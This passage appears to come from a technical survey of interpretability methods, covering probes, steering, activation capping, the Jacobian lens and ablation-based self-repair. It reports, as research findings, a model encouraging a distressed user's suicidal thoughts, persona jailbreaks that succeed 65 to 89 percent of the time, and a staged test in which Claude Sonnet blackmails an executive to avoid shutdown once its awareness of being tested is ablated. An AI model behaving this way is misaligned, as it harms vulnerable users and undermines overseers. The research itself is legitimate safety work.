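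Dividing by the variances, 1 and 1,000,000, changes the direction to (2, 0.0003). The groups are still 4 apart, but the noise from the giant coordinate now has a standard deviation of only 0.3. The noise from the ordinary coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, so the gap is about twice the total noise.

*Don't Ask* also computed the same scores at the start of successive replies in a conversation and found a median correlation of 0.50 between consecutive replies. The researchers then inserted a question asking the model to rate its own state from 0 to 9. The score at the start of the answer correlated at only 0.12 with the score at the start of the reply the model gave without the question, and it shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply caused a shift of the same size, so the interruption seems to matter more than the subject. Anyone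 measuring a model's state during a conversation should therefore avoid doing so just after asking about it.

### Directions that change with the persona

Researchers usually compute trait directions while a model plays its default role as a helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, recomputed them after prompting models to adopt other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed substantially with the persona, and probe performance and the effects of steering varied with these changes. A probe built in the assistant role may therefore work less well when monitoring is most needed, after the model has left that role.

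Models can leave the assistant role without being told to. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B talks with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model's projection onto a direction for the assistant role drifts away from the assistant end over the conversation, and the model eventually encourages suicidal thoughts.

Some directions seem to carry over better. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. A probe trained on the helpful assistant also predicted the choices of very different personas. The two results are compatible because preferences may be more stable than traits, and because an old direction can still work in a new setting even if a freshly computed one would point elsewhere. When the groups are far apart, two directions can both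 separate them despite a large angle between them. Testing whether a probe needs replacing would require comparing the old direction with a new one on the same prompts from the new persona.

The list of traits also affects what a score measures. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared three lists in three model families. Trait directions from two established personality schemes, the Big Five and Myers–Briggs, were nearly at right angles to one another, so a high score on one trait implies little about the others. Directions from an improvised list overlapped substantially. The overlap depended mainly on the list, not the model.

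Some choices of prompts matter less. *PERSONA* (2026) varied which language model wrote the contrasting prompts for its personality directions, and the directions steered Llama-3-8B well even when a small open model had written the prompts. But this test measured average behaviour under steering, not the scores of individual prompts. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for steering differ from the best directions for reading, so directions that all steer well could still rank prompts quite differently.

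## Interventions on a scored direction

A score that beats every chance baseline shows that activations along its direction vary with the concept, but later layers may ignore that variation. To test whether the network uses the direction, researchers change the activation along it and check whether the output changes as the score predicts. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that ordinary least squares, the most basic way to fit a probe, tends to pick directions that fail this test.

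### How a quiet direction takes over a probe

The argument concerns probes that predict a quantity, such as a person's birth year. Ordinary least squares finds the weights that minimise the squared error over n examples. Ridge regression also penalises large weights by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to this error.

To find where the weight goes, describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components. These are perpendicular directions chosen so that, across the dataset, the coordinates along different ones are uncorrelated. The squared error then has no terms that mix two weights, so each weight solves its own small problem. If zⱼ is example j's coordinate along one component and fⱼ is the quantity to predict, both with their averages subtracted, the weight w minimises

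Σ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σ zⱼfⱼ / (Σ zⱼ² + λ). Dividing top and bottom by n turns the sums into averages:

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a tiny covariance produces a large weight if the variance is tinier still. Take a "loud" direction, along which activations vary a lot, and a "quiet" one, along which they hardly vary:

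| Direction | Covariance | Variance | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Quiet | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01 |

The unpenalised probe points almost entirely along the quiet direction, nearly 89 degrees away from the loud one, but the quiet direction contributes little to the prediction. Each direction's contribution to the score's variance is its squared weight times its variance, which is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 for the quiet direction and 0.0625 × 4 = 0.25 for the loud one. With the penalty, the probe points within about 2 degrees of the loud direction.

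Suppose the network uses only the loud coordinate, and two people's activations differ by 2 along the loud direction and by 0.01 along the quiet one. An intervention copies the first person's projection onto the probe's direction into the second person's activation. With the unpenalised direction, this moves the loud coordinate by only 0.0015, so the output barely changes. With the penalised direction, it moves the coordinate by almost exactly 2.

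Sampling noise tends to give low-variance directions large weights, even when they have no true relation to the target. In a sample of n examples, such a direction still has a covariance with the target of about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Dividing by the variance, σᵥ², gives a weight of about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ approaches zero. The penalty prevents this because the denominator can't fall below λ/n. When the penalty is very strong, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so a high-variance direction unrelated to the target still gets almost no weight. Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions has the same structure, with the plain difference of means at the strongly penalised end.

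### Two networks with a known right answer

Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues tested the argument on two networks. The first is a four-layer transformer trained on the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks a belief, meaning the probabilities of the three states given the symbols so far. Both the belief and the prediction it implies have exact formulas, so the researchers could shift the belief along a probe's directions and compare the network's output with the right answer. They used every sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise.

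The second is Llama-2-7B, which completes prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" with a digit for the decade. The researchers took the component of one person's activation along a direction, put it into another person's activation, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the first person's. They used 8,000 prompts and rescaled birth years to have a variance of 1.

The reference method was distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues. It starts with a random direction, swaps the activations' component along that direction between two inputs, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and adjusts the direction to reduce that error. DAS therefore selects a direction only for its effect on the output, not for how well the target can be read from the activations.

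| Network | Direction | Error in reading the target | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Unpenalised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

All errors are mean squares. In both networks, the unpenalised probe reads the target best, but intervening on its direction has almost no effect on the output. In Llama, its error is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. In root-mean-square terms, the predicted decade misses the intended one by 3.7 decades with the unpenalised probe, 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with DAS, so even the best direction gives only partial control.

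Testing the probes on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama but not in the other network. With a fifth of the names held out, the unpenalised Llama probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training names to 0.38 on the new ones, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the other network, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences from the hidden Markov model, and intervening on its direction still had no effect. When that probe was fitted to all the sequences, 91.5 percent of its squared weight lay along a single direction with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸. The covariance along that direction can't be sampling noise, and the researchers don't identify its source.

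They also tested two other explanations. Directions that do nothing individually might work in combination, so they used DAS to search among the 100 most heavily weighted components of the unpenalised Llama probe, but found no combination that changed the output. The ridge probe might also succeed only because it favours high-variance directions, but in Llama it largely ignored the component with the highest variance, which was about 6,700 times that of the probe's own direction. Most components seem to carry no information about birth year, since the covariance was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096. Noise alone would put about 11 components outside that range, and 120 were outside it, so perhaps a hundred carry a real signal.

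The evidence for ridge regression is weaker than the evidence against ordinary least squares. The researchers fitted about a dozen ridge probes to read the target, then picked the penalty that gave the lowest intervention error. Picking the penalty by accuracy on new data might lead to a different choice, and for the hidden Markov model it would lead to almost no penalty. The proof covers only probes that predict quantities, whereas most probes in safety research classify prompts into two groups.

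### When patching wakes a dormant pathway

DAS can mislead too, because a direction may change the output in the right way through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

In an example network with three neurons, an input x gives the neurons the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third contributes to the output, which is always x.

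Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights the first two neurons equally. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their projections differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two neurons and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what a successful patch should produce, but the patch didn't change the third neuron. Instead, the difference in the disconnected first neuron led the patch to activate the dormant second neuron, which is never 2 on any real input.

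Patching along the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), also gives 5. DAS can't distinguish the two directions, because both have zero error on the only thing it measures. Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in real language models too, in tasks such as factual recall, but they also described a case where patching a direction worked as intended.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They argued that it can count explanations as illusions even when most researchers would find them natural and desirable. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has merit, because networks spread information across many coordinates, and a fitted direction will nearly always include some part that the next layer ignores. That part alone doesn't make the explanation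 wrong. But the problem in the three-neuron example doesn't depend on the definition. The patch there works by putting a neuron into a state that never otherwise occurs, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally uses this direction.

Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues tried to reduce the risk of this illusion in Llama by copying only projections that occur in another person's activation. This helps but can't rule the illusion out, because the patch in the three-neuron example also copies a projection that occurs. The agreement between DAS and the ridge probe is better evidence against the illusion. A dormant coordinate has about zero covariance with the target, so a ridge probe gives it little or no weight. The angle of 26.3 degrees between the two directions means about 80 percent of the DAS direction's squared length lies along the ridge probe, so a dormant part could make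 up at most about a fifth. The ridge probe on its own also achieved about nine-tenths of DAS's reduction in error.

### The Assistant Axis

Most directions in safety research stand for something vaguer than birth year, which has a correct answer. *The Assistant Axis* studies a direction that tracks how closely a chatbot keeps to its default character, the helpful assistant. The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

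With the help of another language model, they listed 275 roles, such as "consultant", "jester" and "ghost", and wrote five instructions for adopting each. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged how fully each answer took on the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get vectors for each role. The axis is a difference of means:

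axis = average activation as the default assistant − average over the fully adopted roles

A high projection onto the axis means the model is close to its usual character. The roles themselves differ mainly along a similar direction, so the axis is not an arbitrary contrast. The first principal component of the role vectors had a cosine above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer of every model. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end of this component, and roles such as bard and ghost were at the other.

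To see how the projection changes during a conversation, the researchers had other language models play the user for up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The projection stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help, but fell steadily in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever language model played the user.

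The projection of a model's reply depends mostly on what the user has just written. From a numerical summary of the user's latest message, the researchers could predict 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next reply's projection. The projection can also recover, although the word "drift" suggests that it keeps sliding away. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading tips, and the projection started far from the assistant end. It moved back when the user asked ordinary how-to questions. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

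The projection predicts harmful behaviour moderately well. The researchers built 2,750 opening exchanges from the 275 roles and ten harmless questions, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The projection during the opening correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15 to 27 percent of the variance. Each rate averages over 440 requests, which removes most of the randomness, so predictions about a single reply would be less accurate. Replies with a high projection, near the assistant end, were very rarely harmful. A low projection doesn't show whether the new character is dangerous, since models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

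Because the role instruction affects both the projection and the behaviour, this correlation alone can't show that the direction itself affects behaviour. The researchers therefore also steered the models along it. Steering away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gives its real name and maker. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

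Steering models toward the assistant end of the direction significantly reduced the success rate of attacks that ask a model to adopt a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these attacks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same requests without the character. The steered models usually still engaged with the request but gave a harmless answer.

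A gentler intervention, activation capping, changes an activation only when its projection falls below a threshold τ:

h → h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 times v, which raises the projection to 2. If the projection is 3, nothing changes. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies to these attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same attacks and benchmarks, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for new ones. They also replayed the conversation in which Llama had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

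Interventions can show that a direction matters without showing that it captures most of a model's internal activity. In ordinary chat replies, all the principal components of the role vectors together explained only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in the activations. The researchers think the variance outside these components mostly reflects the content and grammar of the reply. That seems likely, but the axis is a single direction, so a score along it must also leave out the difference between an angel and a demon. The axis may also need recalculating when a model takes on a character, because trait directions change with the persona.

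A direction that accounts for little of the variance can still have a large influence on the output. In the birth-year test, the ridge probe's direction varied thousands of times less than the component that varied most, yet it controlled the answer better than the unpenalised probe's direction did. The steering results are therefore more informative about the axis than the 19 to 34 percent share of variance.

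### Controls for movement that geometry explains

Researchers also change something else inside the model and measure how far the projection onto such an axis moves. The projection can move because of geometry alone. Adding a vector of length 10 whose cosine with the axis is 0.3 immediately raises the projection by 3, even if the rest of the network doesn't react.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, corrected for this in a study of Gemma-3-4B-IT. They built their own axis by running 40 neutral prompts with and without an instruction to play one of four characters. This axis points from the assistant toward the characters, opposite to the direction above. They then steered with individual features from a sparse autoencoder and measured movement along the axis in later layers.

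Each layer transforms what the researchers added, so the cosine alone doesn't give the passive movement several layers later. They estimated it from 40 randomly chosen features. At every layer, they fitted a straight line that predicts a random feature's movement from its cosine with the axis, and subtracted that prediction from the movement of the feature under test:

z = (movement − movement expected at that cosine) / spread of the random features around the line

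Movement here is the difference between the projection when the feature is added and when it is subtracted. Suppose random features with a cosine of 0.3 to the axis move the projection by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the tested feature has the same cosine but moves it by 8. The excess is 5, and dividing it by 2 gives a z of 2.5. Without this correction for cosine, a feature could score highly just by resembling the axis.

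The method supported the main claim. Danilov and colleagues had found eleven features that make text more literary, and noticed that suppressing them made characters talk like the assistant. Adding any of these features also moved the projection toward the characters by more than its cosine predicted, with z between 1.0 and 3.7 at the layer where each had its largest effect. The lowest z-scores are weak evidence, because about one random feature in six would exceed 1.0 in a given direction at a given layer, and choosing the best layer raises that chance. The paper also reports p-values below one in a million at most layers, but these come from comparing the excess with zero across the 40 prompts. They show that a feature's effect is consistent across prompts, which could be equally true of a random feature. The best evidence is that all eleven features moved the projection in the direction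 the text had suggested.

As a second control, the researchers steered with random directions as strong as the real features and had a language model judge the resulting text in the same way. Depending on the layer, 40 to 72 percent of the random directions changed the text consistently enough to pass the test. Most of these changes had no clear theme, and none made a character behave like the assistant. A visible change under steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction means something, but a specific change that random directions don't produce is much stronger evidence.

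The features also show a difference that a single projection would hide. Danilov and colleagues found an immersed, theatrical writing mode that models normally use for role-play and stories. One feature associated with it was active in 4.3 percent of ordinary assistant replies, but in 23 percent of replies to users who expressed stress. In emotional conversations, Gemma switched into this mode immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B shifted into it gradually over several turns.

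Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation because removing a single feature rarely changed even the behaviour they knew was tied to it. The model often carries the same information in several features or at several tokens, so the remaining copies can compensate. An ablation that changes nothing therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the feature.

### The Jacobian lens

The directions so far came from labelled examples, but Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compute theirs from the network's derivatives in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Projecting an activation onto a token's direction estimates how strongly the activation disposes the model to say that token, now or later.

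For one prompt, the Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change at layer ℓ would change the final residual stream. The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over positions in each prompt, and over the later positions that a change could affect:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then apply the fixed matrix J to an activation from any prompt and finish with the model's usual output step. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) spells out, the score for a single token before softmax is again a projection:

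score = h · (Jᵀ Γ u) / r

As in direct logit attribution, u is the token's stored vector, and Γ and r are the final normalisation's gains and divisor. The logit lens, an older method, omits J and treats every layer as if it were the last.

The average may be wrong for the prompt under study. Suppose moving along some direction raises a word's logit by 3 per unit on three-quarters of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average is +2, so on the remaining quarter the lens shows the activation promoting the word when it suppresses it. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, instead computes a linear map for one input that reproduces the model's output almost exactly, but the map must be recomputed for every other input. Gurnee and colleagues average on purpose, to separate what a model is generally disposed to say from how it uses a concept in one context.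 Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the bias from averaging and conclude that the lens mainly predicts a few concepts over a short stretch of future text.

#### Swapping one concept for another

The main causal test swaps two words inside the model. The researchers express part of the activation as a mix of the two words' directions, swap the amounts, and leave the rest unchanged. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap gives it 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

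Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens at the middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal activity changes the answer to "6". Across 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54 percent of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

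To test whether the "ant" direction simply contains some "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model computes the animal first and the number of legs afterwards.

The researchers also built difference-of-means directions for the intermediates without using the lens, then split each into a part made of at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically held only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 questions. As with birth year, the part with more of the variance had less influence on the answer. Swapping the remainder worked on 28 percent of the questions, and on only 6 percent when the researchers held the first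 part at its original value.

Intervening on a high-scoring direction doesn't always change the model's output. In another experiment, Sonnet read passages in languages such as Spanish without being told which language it was. The lens ranked the language's name high about as often in each task. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the answer when the researchers asked for the language, or for a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A direction can therefore score high both in tasks that use it and in tasks that don't, so a successful intervention in one task doesn't show that the direction matters in others.

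Low scores are ambiguous as well. Researchers tested whether many different computations read the same direction by swapping countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that scored low before the swap, especially numbers. The model may compute with small numbers somewhere the lens doesn't reach, or it may represent them along directions that don't match any single word.

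#### Removing what the lens reads

In the ablation tests, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, to target its reasoning rather than its output. In the strongest version, accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on arithmetic problems held up much better when the model could write out its steps. In a milder version, the model described its own stream of consciousness in much more mechanical language, while control changes of the same size left the language close to normal.

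As with probes, the tuned lens direction that predicts best isn't the one with the greatest influence. Like the J-lens, the tuned lens uses one map per layer, but researchers train it to match the model's final output. It predicted the next token better than the J-lens at every layer. Yet on the questions with a hidden step, removing its direction for the intermediate changed the output only about half as much as removing the J-lens direction did.

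One ablation is harder to interpret. In a staged scenario, Sonnet could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test had helped to restrain the model. They may well be right, but removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write the word, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" will reason differently afterwards. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of silently believing the situation is a test from the effect of writing it down.

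#### Outside tests

Anthropic, whose researchers developed the lens, published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of the commentators, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. He does not expect it to flag everything important reliably, and he predicts many false positives, either from errors in the method or from people misreading its output.

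The strictest controls come from *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the smaller model Minerva-7B. It used 25 prompts on which the model held the correct answer internally but didn't give it, mostly because the question contained a false assumption. Removing the J-lens direction for the false answer corrected the reply in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true answer's direction corrected none, although removing the true answer's direction disturbed the output just as much as removing the false answer's. The effect was therefore specific to the false answer, but it was modest, and the removal made the reply worse in three cases. Eighteen of the prompts shared one type of framing, so the result may not extend to others. The study concludes that the lens is more useful for reading a model than for changing it.

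*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports that on this much older and smaller model the lens scored worse than the simpler logit lens at all eleven layers tested. It also found that part of both readouts tracks how common a word is. A constant term in the output step, which both lenses share, correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of word frequency. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large commercial models and say they don't know how the effect depends on size, so both sets of results can be right.

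A reading also depends on which words the researcher counts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested the lens on a model trained to have a hidden awareness of being evaluated. The researchers measured the probability the lens gave to each of several sets of words, including an evaluation-related set from Gurnee and colleagues, and used the AUROC to judge how well each set predicted the model's behaviour. The same activations can get a different AUROC with a different set. They took readings at 11 points across the input, reasoning and output, and used the range of layers that Gurnee and colleagues had identified, so they couldn't pick layers that happened to fit their own labels.

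## Interventions on credited components

Removing a component often changes the logit difference by a different amount than its credit predicts, and sometimes the gap is large. For example, removing a component with a credit of +1.5 can fail to lower the logit difference by 1.5. This problem first became clear in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

### The indirect-object circuit

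In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two 99.3 percent of the time.

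To find the heads that act directly on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They used path patching, which let the change reach the logits only along routes that bypass other attention heads. Three "name-mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and turn the name movers' attention away from it. Two "negative" heads lower the logits of the names they attend to, much like the brake heads in the in-context learning circuit. The researchers speculate that these heads limit the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

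When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had started to copy the name. They labelled eight of these heads "backup" name movers. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers in the intact model.

The full circuit has 26 heads. When the heads outside it were replaced by averages, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the original. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within about 0.1, so this test can't show that a circuit is complete. If a model has two independent routes to the answer, either one will pass the test on its own.

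A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares the resulting logit differences. These were close for random sets of heads. But a search for the worst case found a set whose removal made them differ by 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, so the explanation still has serious gaps.

### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation similar to GPT-2's in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that training with dropout taught GPT-2 to tolerate missing components. McGrath's team gave their model prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared each layer's direct credit with the effect of ablating it.

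In most layers, ablation did less damage than the credit suggests, even though it also deprives later layers of information. When the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, those in layer 20 contributed more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less.

An invented example shows how these two responses can hide a large credit:

| | Credit in the normal run | Credit without the name mover |
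|---|---|---|
| Name mover | +3.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | +2.0 |
| Negative head | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Based on the name mover's credit, the logit difference should fall by 3.0, but it falls by only 0.3. Self-repair is the measured change minus the predicted one, −0.3 − (−3.0) = 2.7. The backup head supplies 2.0 of this, and the negative head supplies 0.7 by subtracting less. In GPT-2 small, the two negative heads account for 39 percent of the self-repair that follows the loss of the name movers, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023).

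Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text by ablating one head at a time in several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually partial on average, but even for a single head it varied greatly from token to token. Later components sometimes didn't compensate at all and sometimes overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head raised the right answer's logit. No fixed correction to a head's credit can therefore predict well what ablating that head will do.

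Some of the repair comes from the rescaling that direct credit leaves out, not from other components responding. Removing a head usually shrinks the final normalisation factor r. If the right answer's logit is 10, dividing by a factor 2 percent smaller adds about 0.2, enough to offset two-fifths of a credit of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct credit on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

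Much of the rest can come from a few MLP neurons that had been opposing the head. Llama-7B's last MLP has 11,008 neurons. For one head, the most helpful of these restored at least 10 percent of the lost credit in more than 40 percent of the cases where the head's credit was largest. In Pythia-160M, the most helpful neurons differed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't prevent the repair by switching off one fixed set of neurons.

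Heads that compensate for an ablation may not exist for that purpose. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup heads copy names in ordinary text even without ablation. They also start copying names when given the name movers' usual input. One explanation is that the name movers output a signal that the name has been copied, and the backup heads act when that signal is missing.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that successive layers' outputs partly oppose each other in five of seven model families. The average cosine between neighbouring outputs was about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. If part of that correction lies along the direction for the answer, the first layer's credit overstates its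 net effect, because removing the layer would also remove the correction.

A head is hard to classify as important or unimportant if it has a large credit but self-repair fully compensates for its ablation. The credit accurately measures what the head wrote in this run, but the ablation shows that the model can do without it. Rushing and Nanda think this ambiguity does limited harm when the aim is only to list a circuit's main parts, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. It is a bigger problem for anyone using the size of the credit.

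### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

The effect of removing a component also depends on what replaces it. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference on this prompt, 1.5 on an average prompt of the same kind, and −2 on a counterfactual prompt with the names swapped. If nothing else in the network responds, the three usual replacements give very different effects:

| Replacement | Change in the logit difference |
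|---|---|
| Zeros | −2.0 |
| The head's average output | −0.5 |
| Its output on the counterfactual prompt | −4.0 |

Replacing a head's output with zeros removes everything the head wrote. Replacing it with the head's average output removes only what is unusual about this prompt and keeps whatever the head writes every time. Replacing it with the head's output on a counterfactual prompt measures the difference between the two prompts. All three give similar results if the head writes almost nothing on average and on the counterfactual prompt. They differ when a large part of the head's output is constant across prompts or when the counterfactual prompt reverses it.

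Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average rather than with zero, because later components may rely on the head's usual output and zeros gave noisy results. Every sentence in their task repeats one name, so averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names, which removed this information but kept the grammar.

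Replacing a component's output with zeros also disturbs the normalisation factor most. Rushing and Nanda examined one late head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its credit was largest. The factor shrank on all of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with zeros, on 98.75 percent when it was replaced with its average, and on 90.66 percent when it was replaced with the head's output on random other text. Zeroing another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head's credit was positive. The attention heads and MLP in each layer of this model run in parallel, so no later component could have caused this. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

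Outputs from other prompts are values that the component really produces, but a single one may be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues therefore averaged the effects of each ablation over 15 different prompts.

### Sign errors in mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested credits on a larger scale, using mistakes that depend on one token. For example, when asked for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus where the method required a plus, did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, and answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers collected 3,253 right and wrong solutions to determinant and integration-by-parts problems from five models. They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's.

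The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70 to 100 percent of the errors with a clear lead, depending on the model and task. Correct signs usually peaked just as late, except for determinants in Gemma. The credits pointed to a few late MLP layers in each model, and the same layers wrote both right and wrong signs.

#### Stamps and amplifiers

These layers work in two ways. A "stamp" pushes toward minus whatever the model is writing, while an "amplifier" pushes toward whichever sign the model is writing. To tell them apart, the researchers compared a layer's credit toward the written sign when that sign was a plus and when it was a minus. These are the averages for determinants:

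| MLP layer | Solutions | Model wrote plus | Model wrote minus | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 75 | Errors | −0.72 | +1.74 | Stamp |
| Llama, layer 79 | Errors | +2.99 | +1.13 | Amplifier |
| Gemma, layer 58 | Errors | −0.98 | +2.18 | Stamp |
| Gemma, layer 58 | Correct | +2.30 | +4.56 | Amplifier |

Averaging over all of Qwen's errors would combine a push against the written sign with a larger push toward it, which would hide the fact that the layer always pushes toward minus. Gemma's layer 58 changes role between wrong and right answers, so a layer's role doesn't always depend on the layer alone.

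None of the credited layers always pushed toward plus. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models learn to expect minus signs because written mathematics puts a sign on negative results but not on positive ones. One of Qwen's stamps was present before the model was trained as a chatbot, which fits this idea, but the researchers did not measure how often the signs occur in training text.

#### Removing the credited layers

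Before scoring each model on a second batch of problems, the researchers fixed their predictions and set a numerical pass mark for each prediction. Of the 29 predictions, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly missed. One of the passes, for steering Llama, was labelled exploratory. The researchers had set the pass marks using the first batch, and for Phi-4 they had predicted that the interventions would fail. The score therefore shows that the results repeat on new problems, but not that they could have been predicted from the credits alone.

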